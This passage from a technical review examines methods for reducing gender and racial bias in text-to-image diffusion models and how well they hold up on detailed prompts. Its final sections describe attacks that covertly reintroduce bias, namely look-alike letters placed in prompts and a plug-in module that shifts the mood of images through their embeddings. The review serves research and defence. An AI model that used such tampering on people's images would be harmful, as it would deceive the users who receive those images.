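Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the matrices that turn word embeddings into keys and values for cross-attention. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start with a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. They look for a new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

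The first sum moves each edited concept $c_i$ toward a new output $v_i^*$, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. For debiasing, the new output is

$$v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}(c_i + \alpha_1a_1 + \dots + \alpha_pa_p)$$

where the $a$ vectors are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female". After the edit, "doctor" acts as if the user had added a measured amount of each.

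The solution needs no training. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$W\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^T + \sum_{P}c_jc_j^T\Big) = \sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^T$$

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracketed matrix, $M$, gives $W$. To guarantee that the inverse exists, Gandikota and colleagues also preserve one vector along each axis of the embedding space. The calculation takes less than a minute, and according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

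The same algebra shows how an edit spreads. If $c$ is the only edited word, the output for any other word $d$ changes by

$$Wd - W^{\text{old}}d = (v^*-W^{\text{old}}c)\,(c^TM^{-1}d)$$

Suppose "doctor" and "teacher" have embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the edit preserves only the axes, each with a weight of 0.1. Then "doctor" receives 91% of the intended change and "teacher" receives 55%. If the edit adds women to images of doctors, it also adds them to images of teachers, who were mostly women already.

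Adding "teacher" to $P$ reduces this interference. *MIST* (2024) warns of the same effect between CEOs and teachers. It instead edits the marker at the end of the prompt, because that marker's embedding summarises the whole text.

The right values of $\alpha$ differ between professions, so UCE finds them by trial and error. It generates images, uses CLIP to count the men and women, and adjusts $\alpha$ in proportion to the remaining gap. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the target, UCE adds it to the preserved set. Across the professions in a standard list, the average deviation from equal shares fell from 0.67 to 0.22, equivalent to a gender split going from 84/16 to 61/39.

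UCE shifts the model's representation of "doctor" to a point where the random starting noise should produce men and women about equally often. It does not set the gender in any individual image. The balance holds for the wording used in tuning, but other words in the prompt may disrupt it.

### Fine-tuning toward a target mix

Shen and colleagues retrain the model on its own images. They generate 24 images from one prompt and use a classifier to estimate the probability that each face belongs to each group. They then use a matching step to choose which images to change so that the batch reaches the target with the least total change.

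Suppose four images have estimated probabilities of showing a woman of 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and the target is half women. The method draws four random labels from the target distribution, gives any "woman" labels to the images most likely to show one, and averages over all possible draws. The 0.45 image receives "woman" in 15 of 16 cases, and the 0.05 image receives "man" just as often. For the middle two, the more likely label has a probability of 11 in 16. Training skips images whose more likely label has a probability below 0.8, so it would push the first image toward a woman, keep the last as a man and leave the middle two alone.

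Training also penalises unrealistic faces and changes to the rest of the picture. Calculating how a weight affects the finished image requires working backwards through about 20 denoising steps, over which the exact gradient grows uncontrollably. Shen and colleagues therefore drop the gradient terms that link one step to another.

Adjusting the text encoder by training on 1,000 occupations reduced gender bias from 0.67 to 0.23 on 50 other occupations. With the same method, correcting race alone raised gender bias to 0.74, but correcting both together lowered gender bias to 0.16 and racial bias from 0.42 to 0.09. Fine-tuning the denoising network instead sometimes produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender although they looked like the other. The training took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors.

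This method assumes that prompts resemble the training set and that the face detector finds the relevant person. If an image contains several faces, the loss uses only the largest.

### Steering while the image forms

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene during denoising. Fair Diffusion (2023) looks for an occupation on a prepared list, picks a gender at random and adjusts the guidance to match. Shen and colleagues point out that it can't help with occupations that aren't on the list.

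H. Li and colleagues published a method in 2024 that finds a direction inside the model for each group and adds it during generation. In the comparison by Gaintseva and colleagues, the method raised the share of women among CEOs from 3% to 45%, but the share of men among nurses stayed below 1%.

Parihar and colleagues, also in 2024, guide all the images in a batch together. A separate network predicts the batch's mix of groups, and the guidance moves the images toward the target mix. The method needs a batch, so it can't balance groups when a user asks for only one picture.

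EquiSteer works on single images. Its developers run 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man" and "a woman" in matching scenes, and record how the cross-attention outputs differ. This gives a steering vector for each gender. At generation time, the software picks a gender at random and changes the output $x$ for each image region to

$$x' = (I - UU^T)\,x + \alpha s$$

The columns of $U$ span the steering vectors for all groups, so the first term removes any existing gender signal, as the embedding projection does. The second term adds the vector $s$ for the chosen gender. Its strength $\alpha$ matches the signal that prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" normally produce.

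Steering every image would override users who had specified a gender, so EquiSteer first applies a gate. In the first denoising step, it measures how strongly any region of the image matches each steering vector. If the match exceeds a threshold, EquiSteer does not steer the image. The threshold is halfway between the average match for prompts that state a gender and the average for prompts that don't. When prompts asked for a male professional, about 73% of images showed men without the gate, compared with more than 99% with it.

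For the prompt "a photo of a nurse", the share of men in the images rose from 0.7% to 43%, and the share of women among technicians rose from 0.7% to 37.5%. The gate still wrongly skips some neutral prompts and changes some that specify a gender.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* describes text embedding steering (TES), which repeatedly adjusts the prompt embedding as the picture forms. TES makes a quick preview from each starting noise, ranks the previews from most male to most female, and assigns half to each gender. Between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, it estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to compare that estimate with "a male person" and "a female person". It then changes the embedding to bring the picture closer to its assigned gender while keeping it matched to the profession.

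Repeated adjustments lowered the gender imbalance from 0.82 without debiasing to 0.29, while a single early adjustment left it almost unchanged at 0.81. The repeated adjustments also raised the time per image from 3.2 to 37.3 seconds. The ranking needs a set of images to divide, so the published procedure doesn't specify which gender to assign when a user asks for only one image.

### Why the comparisons disagree

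Three of these papers compare several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores below measure gender imbalance, with 0 meaning equal shares. The gaps in the EquiSteer column are doubled to show the difference between the two shares. The papers use different occupations and classifiers, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns.

| Method | Shen and colleagues | EquiSteer paper | TES paper |
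|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Added fairness instruction | 0.56 | – | 0.46 |
| ITI-GEN (learned tokens) | – | – | 0.39 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning toward a target | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Fair Diffusion | – | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Latent directions | – | 0.49 | – |
| Batch guidance | – | – | 0.41 |
| EquiSteer | – | 0.10 | – |
| TES | – | – | 0.09 |

The paper's own method scores best in each column. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method and may run older ones with settings that don't suit the new test. Fair Diffusion more than halves the imbalance in one column and slightly worsens it in another.

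UCE's results can depend heavily on the set-up. None of the three papers came close to reproducing the improvement UCE's developers reported. In the EquiSteer comparison, the edited model also followed ordinary prompts much less closely, and its CLIP score fell from 26.4 to 18.1. Gandikota and colleagues saw damage on that scale only after erasing hundreds of artists' styles, so the rerun may have gone wrong. A faulty rerun can't explain the other two columns, where UCE preserved prompt matching well but still had little effect on gender.

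The TES figures also need some caution. The paper reports identical baseline scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for version 2.1 with different prompt wording, so at least one label is probably wrong. Fine-tuning has the most consistent support because it clearly reduced the imbalance in all three comparisons, two of which other teams ran.

### Which mix to aim for

Most of these methods aim to show each group equally often. Gaintseva and colleagues define fairness as closeness to a uniform distribution, which is easy to measure and doesn't carry today's occupational imbalances into the images. But a group's target share depends on how the method categorizes people. EquiSteer uses five racial categories, so its target for Latino people is 20%. Shen and colleagues use four, one of which combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so those three groups share a target of 25%.

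Shen and colleagues argue that equality isn't always the right goal and that users should be able to set the target. As an example, they set a target of 75% young and 25% old people, where "old" starts at about 40. Correcting only gender and race had reduced the share of old people from 20% to 15%, and adding the age target raised it to 24.8%. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met all three targets by drawing young white women and old Black men.

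Another possible target is the real share of each group in an occupation. This would suit a picture meant to show a profession as it is, but it would keep pilots mostly male. It also requires choosing a country and year, and the figures don't exist for "a successful person". The generator could use figures from the user's own area, but a user in Norway may want a street scene in Lagos.

None of the methods described here uses real-world or local demographic shares as its default target, although Shen and colleagues' training could accept either. OpenAI chose to show a "broad range of identities and experiences", acknowledged that the result might not match the population of any region, and expected to let users customise the behaviour. Any fixed target will also be wrong for some prompts, such as historical scenes in which the setting implies who was there.

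### What each approach is likely to miss

Several words together can carry a bias that none of them shows alone. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" produced men in 50% of images and "successful person" in 88%. UCE edits the keys and values for a listed concept, so if a prompt about a doctor also mentions motorcycles, the unedited word can still lead the model to generate men. A projection applied to every word should remove some of that influence, but it can't remove the denoising network's learned associations between motorcycles and the people around them.

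EquiSteer acts on the combined effect of all the words, which should help. But its gate may skip the correction if the motorcycles produce a male signal strong enough for the software to treat the prompt as if it had specified a man. Its developers set the gender threshold using only short prompts about cleaners and counsellors.

Methods that depend on a list can miss any trigger outside it. Fair Diffusion should fail completely if the user describes a job without naming it, as in "someone who repairs engines". UCE may have a slight effect on such a prompt, depending on how closely its embedding resembles an edited one. Fine-tuning on 1,000 occupations should cover more prompts, but a personality trait or a hobby may still fall outside what the model learned. A language model that rewrites prompts needs no list of occupations, but it may leave a detailed prompt unchanged because the description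 seems complete, even though it never gives the person's gender.

Prompts with several people are difficult for nearly all these methods. EquiSteer adds the same vector to every image region, so it may turn "two doctors" into two women or two men rather than a mixed pair. If the prompt asks for "a male doctor and a nurse", the word "male" can trigger the gate and leave the nurse uncorrected. TES has a similar problem because it compares the whole picture with a description of one person. Prompt rewriting is the only approach here that can describe each person separately, but the generator may still mix up the descriptions, as in OpenAI's violinist example.

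## Does debiasing survive prompts with more detail than it was tested on?

Debiasing often weakens when a prompt also mentions clothing, an activity or a second person. How much it weakens varies a lot between methods, and some methods that seem to fail because of added detail had already failed on many short prompts.

Ordinary details in a prompt can carry strong gender associations. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) created 3,217 prompts that described everyday activities, objects and settings without stating anyone's gender. They made 200 images per prompt with each of five generators and discarded those with no people or with people of different genders, which left about 2.3 million. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and human contact, and men in technical work and physical labour. The generators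 also showed too few women in activities involving money. Implicit bias triggers are therefore common in prompts that people might well type, but the study did not test whether debiasing removes their effect.

### Searching for prompts that bring the bias back

Plitsis and colleagues tested that with Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS), a program that looks for triggers automatically. A language model proposes prompts for a photo of a person, under instructions not to mention gender. A classifier then reads the image generator's internal activations partway through denoising and estimates whether the picture will show a man or a woman. For a target group $a$, such as men, the program looks for the prompt $s$ with the highest score:

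$$J(a,s)=\log P(s)+\lambda\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(A=a\mid s,\text{noise}_i)\right)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, and the sum averages the classifier's estimates over $K$ sets of random noise. The first term favours natural text that follows the instructions, and the second favours a skewed result.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the classifier's estimate counts relative to the phrase's likelihood. The exponential of $J$ is $P(s)$ multiplied by the classifier's average estimate to the power of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, a phrase that raises the estimated chance of a man from 50% to 60% can outscore the alternative even if it is six times less likely under the language model. With $\lambda=100$, the phrase can be about 80 million times less likely.

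BGPS writes each prompt one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, using beam search. At each step, it extends ten unfinished prompts in many ways, scores the results and keeps the best ten. Some random sampling makes repeated runs produce different prompts. Each prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on an H100 processor. BGPS needs the generator's activations, so a developer or auditor can use it but an ordinary customer of a closed service can't.

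Plitsis and colleagues ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions. One was fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method, and the other used DiffLens, which adjusts internal features during generation. From each set of 100 prompts, they removed those that revealed gender, with help from a language model, then made ten images from each remaining prompt. The table gives the share of images showing men.

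| Source of prompts | No debiasing | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, neutral instructions | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Search for men ($\lambda=100$) | 91% | 76% | 67% |

On the fine-tuned model, the share of men was 27 percentage points higher with prompts found by search than with human-written ones, but most of that increase did not require a search. Prompts written by a language model under neutral instructions added 10 points, and telling the language model to favour men added another 14. The search added the last 3, which is within the margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. Because the weakness appears without a search, ordinary users are more likely to run into it.

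The human-written prompts also gave fine-tuning an advantage, since they all used the same short template, "a photo of the face of a [occupation]." Shen and colleagues had written them to test their own method.

The search mattered more for DiffLens, where simply telling the language model to favour men had almost no effect. But DiffLens had overcorrected on the human-written prompts, with women in 69% of images. The searched prompts lowered that to 33%, which put men in the majority but left the split almost as far from equal as before (17 points instead of 19).

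Searching for prompts that produce images of women was less successful. On the fine-tuned model, the searched prompts produced 42% women, compared with 36% for neutral prompts written by a language model. On DiffLens, they produced 71%, barely above the 69% from human-written prompts.

Some searched prompts also broke the rule against revealing gender. Plitsis and colleagues removed 22% of the male-targeted prompts for the fine-tuned model and 10% of those for DiffLens for this reason. Their screening may have missed others, since one of their published examples of a hidden trigger contains the word "her". When they asked GPT-5 to rate the prompts' plausibility, the searched ones scored 2.6 and the human-written ones 3.8. The 76% figure is best read as a stress-test result, and the 59% from neutral instructions is probably closer to what a user would see.

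The search can choose the occupation as well as the details, so it could produce more men simply by writing about mechanics. To separate the two effects, Plitsis and colleagues fixed the occupation and let the search write the rest, although they report this test only for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without debiasing. With neutral instructions, 67% of the images of doctors showed men. This rose to 82% when the search favoured men, while 78% showed women when it favoured women. Images of engineers ranged from 84% men to 68% women.

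A short phrase was enough to cause such a shift. The model drew men in 58% of images of an artist, but in 79% when the artist was "focusing intently". When the artist was "ethereally beautiful", 84% of the images showed women. Screens, saxophones and thoughtful expressions tended to appear with men, and gardens, libraries and cosy rooms with women. Most of the words that increased the share of men did not appear in the neutral prompts, so developers who collected triggers from typical prompts would have missed them.

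The results for race were similar, though the search contributed less. With human-written prompts, the classifier labelled people as white in 28% of the fine-tuned model's images, using a category that also included Middle Eastern and Latino people. Neutral prompts written by a language model raised that share to 48% and cut the share of Black people from 23% to 13%. Searching for prompts that would increase the white share produced a share of only 40%, less than the 48% without the search.

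Plitsis and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model for another 2,000 steps, using either the prompts their search had found or standard occupation prompts. When tested on searched prompts, the first version drew men in 47% of images and the second in 71%. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from narrow training prompts, which developers can fix. However, the experiment was preliminary, and they published no matching test for prompts that favour women. The version trained on searched prompts drew men in only 41% to 47% of images across the three settings, so it may have begun to favour women.

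### Adding a hat or a briefcase

*How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) uses much smaller changes to the prompt. Its main example is "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In CLIP's embedding space, "pink" is close to the average embedding for women, while "hat" is closer to the one for men. Together, the two words tend to produce an image of a woman, adding to the female association of "assistant".

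They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 36 occupations, with 200 images for each, and added clothing or objects in various colours to the prompts. They compared their own method, context bias control, with three others: latent directions, which adds a group's direction inside the model; batch guidance, which steers a batch toward a target mix; and FairQueue, which builds on learned tokens.

The table compares results for short prompts with results for prompts that have an added item. Imbalance is the fairness discrepancy (FD), which here appears to range from 0, when gender shares are equal, to 1, when everyone has the same gender. Fidelity is a model's rating of how well the image matches the prompt, and higher is better.

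| Method | CEO | Mechanic | Nurse | All occupations | Fidelity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.74 → 0.63 |
| Latent directions | 0.17 → 0.37 | 0.09 → 0.42 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.61 → 0.58 |
| Batch guidance | 0.04 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.33 → 0.45 |
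| Context bias control | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.68 → 0.62 |

With more detailed prompts, batch guidance's gender imbalance for CEOs rose from 0.04 to 0.61, equivalent to a split going from about 52/48 to 80/20. Across all occupations, it rose only from 0.68 to 0.73. Batch guidance had never balanced the images of mechanics or nurses, so their imbalance could not rise much.

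The main results table in *How Bias Binds* lists five occupations individually, but they are not typical of the full set. When context was added to the prompts, the average imbalance for these five rose from 0.53 to 0.75 under batch guidance and from 0.39 to 0.57 under latent directions. Over the full set, latent directions did not get worse. The full-set averages mostly show that both methods worked poorly even without added context, although Li and colleagues present their results as a failure of debiasing when context is added. Their data do show such failures for particular occupations.

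Adding items to the prompt sometimes reduced the gender imbalance. Without debiasing, the imbalance for nurses fell from 0.97 to 0.63, presumably because some of the items led the model to generate more men. With batch guidance, it was still 0.90 on the same prompts, so prompts that described a nurse's accessories produced a more even mix without debiasing.

The effect of an item also depended on the job, so a fixed list of "male" and "female" objects would predict the imbalance poorly. Mentioning a briefcase reduced the imbalance for secretaries, while mentioning a scarf raised it for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9. Green hats also raised it for assistants but had less effect on farmers and guards.

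FairQueue stayed balanced throughout, but many of its images no longer showed the requested occupation. Its fidelity score for nurses was 0.12 on short prompts, compared with 0.67 for the unmodified model. Its images of doctors looked much like its images of assistants. A generator can easily avoid occupational stereotypes if it doesn't depict the occupation, so FairQueue's fairness scores mean little on their own.

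To measure how much the added words contribute, Li and colleagues propose a bias adherence score. For a main word $m$, such as "assistant", and a gender $k$, they calculate

$$B_{m,k}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq m}\exp\left[\left(\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i)\right)/\tau\right]}{\sum_{i}\exp\left[\left(\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i)\right)/\tau\right]}$$

where $c_i$ is the embedding of each selected word, $p_k$ is the average embedding for that gender and $\tau$ controls how far the largest terms dominate. Each word gets more weight if it is similar to the main word and to the gender. $B_{m,k}$ is then the share of the total weight that comes from the added words, and the final score is its largest distance from 0.5 for either gender.

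This is an odd measure of gender bias, because 0.5 means that the main word and the added words contribute equally, not that men and women are balanced. If every word had the same weight, one added word would give $B=0.5$ and three would give 0.75, even if none were associated with gender. The score therefore depends partly on how many words the researcher selects.

The bias adherence score is more useful for setting the initial correction in context bias control. That method first removes the gender component from the embeddings of the words added to the prompt. At each denoising step, it then checks which gender the emerging image resembles more and mixes in some of the component for the other gender. Without the score, the average imbalance rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

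Li and colleagues also varied which words they corrected in the pink-hat prompt. Removing the female component from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone barely changed the picture. Correcting the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a man, which suggests that the gender information had spread to neighbouring words. Correcting both phrases produced a hat with nobody wearing it. The embedding for "woman" also encodes the concept of a person, so removing too much of it can remove the person from the picture.

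Context bias control did best in the comparison, with an imbalance of 0.04 and almost no loss of fidelity relative to the unmodified model on the same prompts. But its developers ran the comparison, and no other team's results are available to check it against.

### Two people in contrasting roles

Adding a second person to a picture can change how the generator draws the first. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested this on DALL·E 3 with their Paired Stereotype Test. They took 20 occupations that people tend to associate with men and 20 associated with women, and requested one of each in the same picture. They used every pairing in both left-right orders, for 800 prompts. For comparison, they generated three pictures of each occupation alone. Human annotators judged whether each figure looked masculine or feminine.

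The stereotype score is the percentage of figures who match the stereotype minus the percentage who don't. It was 10 for people alone and 47 for pairs, so the share of figures matching the stereotype rose from 55% to 74%.

| Figures | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Women in female-typed jobs | 75% | 73% |
| Women in male-typed jobs | 65% | 25% |
| Women overall | 70% | 49% |

When DALL·E 3 drew one person, it drew mostly women, both in jobs stereotyped as female and in jobs stereotyped as male. Its stereotype score was low because the score averaged the first result, which fits the stereotype, with the second, which reverses it. When it drew two people, the overall gender mix was almost exactly even, but it put men and women in the jobs stereotyped for their gender.

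This helps explain an apparent conflict with OpenAI's own tests, in which prompts for several people produced a much more even gender mix than prompts for one. Counting the men and women doesn't show how roles are divided between them, so testers also have to record each person's role.

The single-person sample had only 120 images. Its three rounds had stereotype scores of 20, −5 and 15, and their average of 10 has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. That margin is too small to explain the rise in the score for male-typed jobs from −30 to 50.

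The cause is less clear, because every pair combined a male-typed job with a female-typed one, so the test changed both the number of people and the contrast between their roles. Wan and Chang attribute the effect to the contrast, which seems plausible, but they would have needed pairs without that contrast, such as a CEO and a mechanic, to confirm it. They tested only DALL·E 3, because the version of Stable Diffusion they tried usually failed to draw two distinct people.

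A related test paired senior and junior roles in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The stereotype score was 5 when people were pictured alone and 19 when they were pictured in pairs. Adding a sentence saying that anyone can hold either role, regardless of gender, changed the score for pairs to −11, a smaller imbalance in the opposite direction. For the ten most stereotyped occupations, a similar sentence lowered the score from 92 to 26.

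Wan and Chang got closer to balance with FairCritic, in which a vision-language model looks at several finished images and writes extra guidance for the generator. After one round, the score fell from 47 to 2 for occupations and from 19 to 5 for senior and junior roles. Because FairCritic checks the actual pictures, it doesn't need to predict which words will cause trouble. But someone has to generate and pay for a set of images before it can correct anything.

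### Neutral wording and other languages

Users might try to avoid stereotypes by describing what a person does without naming the job. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested this with MAGBIG, a set of 3,630 prompts in nine languages. In English, for example, it pairs "an accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others". They ran the prompts through five multilingual generators and analysed more than 1.8 million images.

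The bias score is the average distance between one gender's share of the images and 50%. With 100 images per prompt, a generator that chose gender by coin flip would score about 0.04, and every model scored well above that. Indirect descriptions often lowered the score but did not come close to removing the bias. The extra detail helped here, perhaps because the job title itself was the strongest trigger of the bias.

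With the indirect wording, the models often drew a whole scene when the prompt requested a face, and the median number of attempts needed to get 100 visible faces rose in all five models. It rose from 109 to 122 for the older MultiFusion and from 100 to 106 for the newer CogView4.

The prompt's language also changed the gender balance. MultiFusion was considerably more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. Prompts in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender, did not produce balanced images either. In German, Friedrich and colleagues tried the "gender star", which combines both forms in one word, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer. It lowered the bias slightly, but mostly by replacing men with women in the images. The text encoder splits the word into pieces that include the feminine ending, and the star seems to have little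 effect.

Low bias scores can be misleading. Prompts in languages that a model had not learned produced a gender mix close to random, but much of the rest of the image was close to random too. Prompts that explicitly named women produced almost only women, so the models can draw a female firefighter but don't do so by default. Fair Diffusion also reduced the bias much more than neutral wording did.

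These tests mostly used unmodified models, so they don't show how a debiased generator would respond to German or to an indirect job description. They still give reason for concern, because Fair Diffusion depends on recognising an occupation from a list, and developers tuned the other methods mainly on short English prompts. Translating every request into English first might avoid some of the language problem, but the translation could specify a gender that the original left open.

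### How far the results apply to newer models

The prompt searches and the pink-hat experiment tested debiasing methods only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022. Newer generators still respond to implicit triggers. Plitsis and colleagues told a language model to write subtly biased prompts for FLUX, an open model, and got 81% men or 68% women, depending on which gender the prompts targeted. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced 79% men or 47% women. These simple instructions worked better than the automated search on both models, though the researchers had reduced the search's sampling to save computing time.

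Other evidence suggests that the occupation matters more than the setting. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated scenes and made 66,240 images with FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Nurses were women in 99% of images from every model, and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%. The shares hardly differed whether the prompt gave no scene, a typical workplace, or a place unrelated to the job.

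These results are compatible with the searches that found strong triggers. Kolli and colleagues removed settings that might introduce stereotypes, so their prompts were unlikely to include anything like a pink hat. They also highlight occupations with especially stable results, and a share of 99% can hardly increase. Their study shows that neutral scenery does not correct a strong stereotype, but it does not show that every detail is harmless.

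One of their headline results is that visual features became more concentrated in unrelated settings, but this was true only when they pooled all occupations. On a scale where 1 means that every image has the same feature, the pooled score rose from 0.45 to 0.50, but the score fell from 0.72 to 0.69 when they scored each occupation separately. The unrelated settings made different occupations look more alike, which is easy to misread as each occupation becoming more stereotyped.

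Debiasing methods do not always transfer to these newer models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FairFlow* that FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 process words and image regions together, so each can influence the other at every layer. Older methods edit a separate cross-attention step, which has no direct equivalent in these models. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3's internal representation of a neutral occupation prompt moved toward the stereotyped gender early in generation. A correction to the text alone may therefore fade as the image forms.

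FairFlow adds learned directions to the image features at a few influential layers. The researchers scored fairness from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups appear equally. On gender, the FLUX model scored 0.08 unmodified, 0.24 with FairImagen and 0.60 with FairFlow. With six images per prompt, choosing men or women at random would average only about 0.69 if they scored each prompt separately, so FairFlow may be closer to balance than its score suggests. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion scored slightly higher than FairFlow on gender, 0.65 against 0.60, but badly damaged image quality.

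Chen and colleagues then tried 50 prompts describing more complex scenes, generated with Google's Gemini 3. FairFlow still improved the balance on both models with little loss of fidelity, while Fair Diffusion again improved fairness but degraded the images. This is the most direct evidence that debiasing can survive added detail on a newer architecture. However, it comes from FairFlow's own developers, who did not select the scenes for their gender associations. A language model told to favour men might still find prompts that undo much of the correction, as one did with the fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

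## Can someone deliberately push bias back into the images?

Researchers have found several ways to deliberately push bias back into generated images, though most require the attacker to control some of the software that turns a user's prompt into an image. The attacks that matter for debiasing change other people's images without their knowledge.

The attacker with the least access supplies text that others use, for example through a prompt-writing tool or a shared collection of prompts. The maker of a plug-in has more control, because it can change every prompt embedding before it reaches the image generator. Someone who tampers with training data or releases a modified model can build the bias into the weights. The company that runs the service can do any of this, and can also limit the altered images to users in certain countries. Researchers suggest propaganda, covert advertising and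 the spread of racist stereotypes as likely motives.

### Look-alike letters in the prompt

Capital A looks the same in the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets, but computers store it as three different characters. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in English prompts with such look-alikes. They needed no access to the model beyond submitting prompts. A user who copied an altered prompt would probably not notice the change.

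In DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing one letter in a minor word such as "of" with a letter from another alphabet could shift faces, clothing and buildings toward the culture associated with that alphabet. For Stable Diffusion, researchers measured how much more closely the images matched a prompt that named the culture after the replacement. This measures a change in cultural content, not the share of images showing each group, so it can't be compared with a fairness score. The evidence for DALL·E 2 comes mostly from sets of four example pictures.

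Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder, CLIP. It places characters from each script in a separate region of its embedding space, in a direction it also associates with the matching culture. When they added the difference between two regions to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt, the images shifted in much the same way, even though the prompt contained no unusual letters.

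They also retrained the encoder to treat five look-alike characters as the Latin letters they resemble. This removed nearly all of the effect and barely changed image quality, but they tested it only on those five. An encoder trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant link between scripts and cultures, although they checked only its embeddings, not images made with it. They proposed filtering out foreign characters, but did not test this and noted that it would stop people from writing names in their own script.

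Longer prompts tended to weaken the effect. Accidental triggers, by contrast, often come from added detail.

### One direction for a whole mood

*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to give images a slant that has no fixed visual sign. A negative mood, for example, may appear as a frown in one picture and a run-down street in another. The attack uses a small module that changes the prompt embedding after the text encoder produces it. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or the user's prompt in advance, but must get the module into the software.

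The method relies on a general direction in embedding space. If two prompts describe the same scene, one neutrally and one negatively, the difference between their embeddings reflects both the mood and the particular words. Averaging these differences over many pairs cancels much of what is specific to each scene and keeps what the pairs share. Huang and colleagues found that this average also worked on new scenes. Their module adjusts its strength to each prompt, which keeps the altered image closer to the original.

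The module was tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 captions about people. A vision-language model compared each original image with its altered version and labeled the altered one more negative, more positive or about the same. It labeled 80.2% of the altered images more negative. When the module was set to produce a positive mood instead, it labeled 83.7% more positive.

The judge also made mistakes when comparing an unaltered image with an identical copy, calling one more negative 14.4% of the time and more positive 6.7% of the time. These errors are too small to explain the main result. With the newer SDXL, however, the judge called one of two identical images more positive in 46.9% of cases. Because the images were identical, this reflects a flaw in the test, although Huang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that SDXL tends to make cheerful pictures.

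With the negative module, the judge rated SDXL's altered images of people more negative in 35.1% of cases and more positive in 33.4%, so the evidence for that setting is weak. Other results were stronger:

| Model and subject | "More negative" without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, people | 14% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, animals | 9% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, nature | 8% | 89% |
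| SDXL, people | 2% | 35% |
| SDXL, animals | 3% | 96% |
| FLUX | 8% | 65% |
| MUSE | 11% | 91% |

The module was trained only on scenes with people, so the results for animals and nature support the idea of a general direction. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which is a diffusion model, unlike MUSE, so the weakness isn't limited to one type of generator.

Twenty-four people then compared pairs of original and altered images. When asked which was more likely to contain a planted bias, they chose the altered image 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and were otherwise unsure. When asked which looked more negative, they chose the altered image 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. They could see the difference in mood but did not recognise it as tampering. Ordinary users would find the tampering even harder to spot, since they never see the original. The study did not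 measure whether such images change anyone's opinions.

### Why two debiasing methods barely helped

Huang and colleagues tried two debiasing methods against the negative module. Chuang and colleagues' projection, which removes chosen directions from the prompt embedding, lowered the success rate from 80.2% to 78.2%. A method by Kim and colleagues, which changes the marker at the end of the prompt, lowered it to 79.6%.

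The algebra of projection suggests why it did so little. If $z$ is the original embedding, $v$ is the attacker's change and $P$ is the projection, then

$$P(z+v)=Pz+Pv$$

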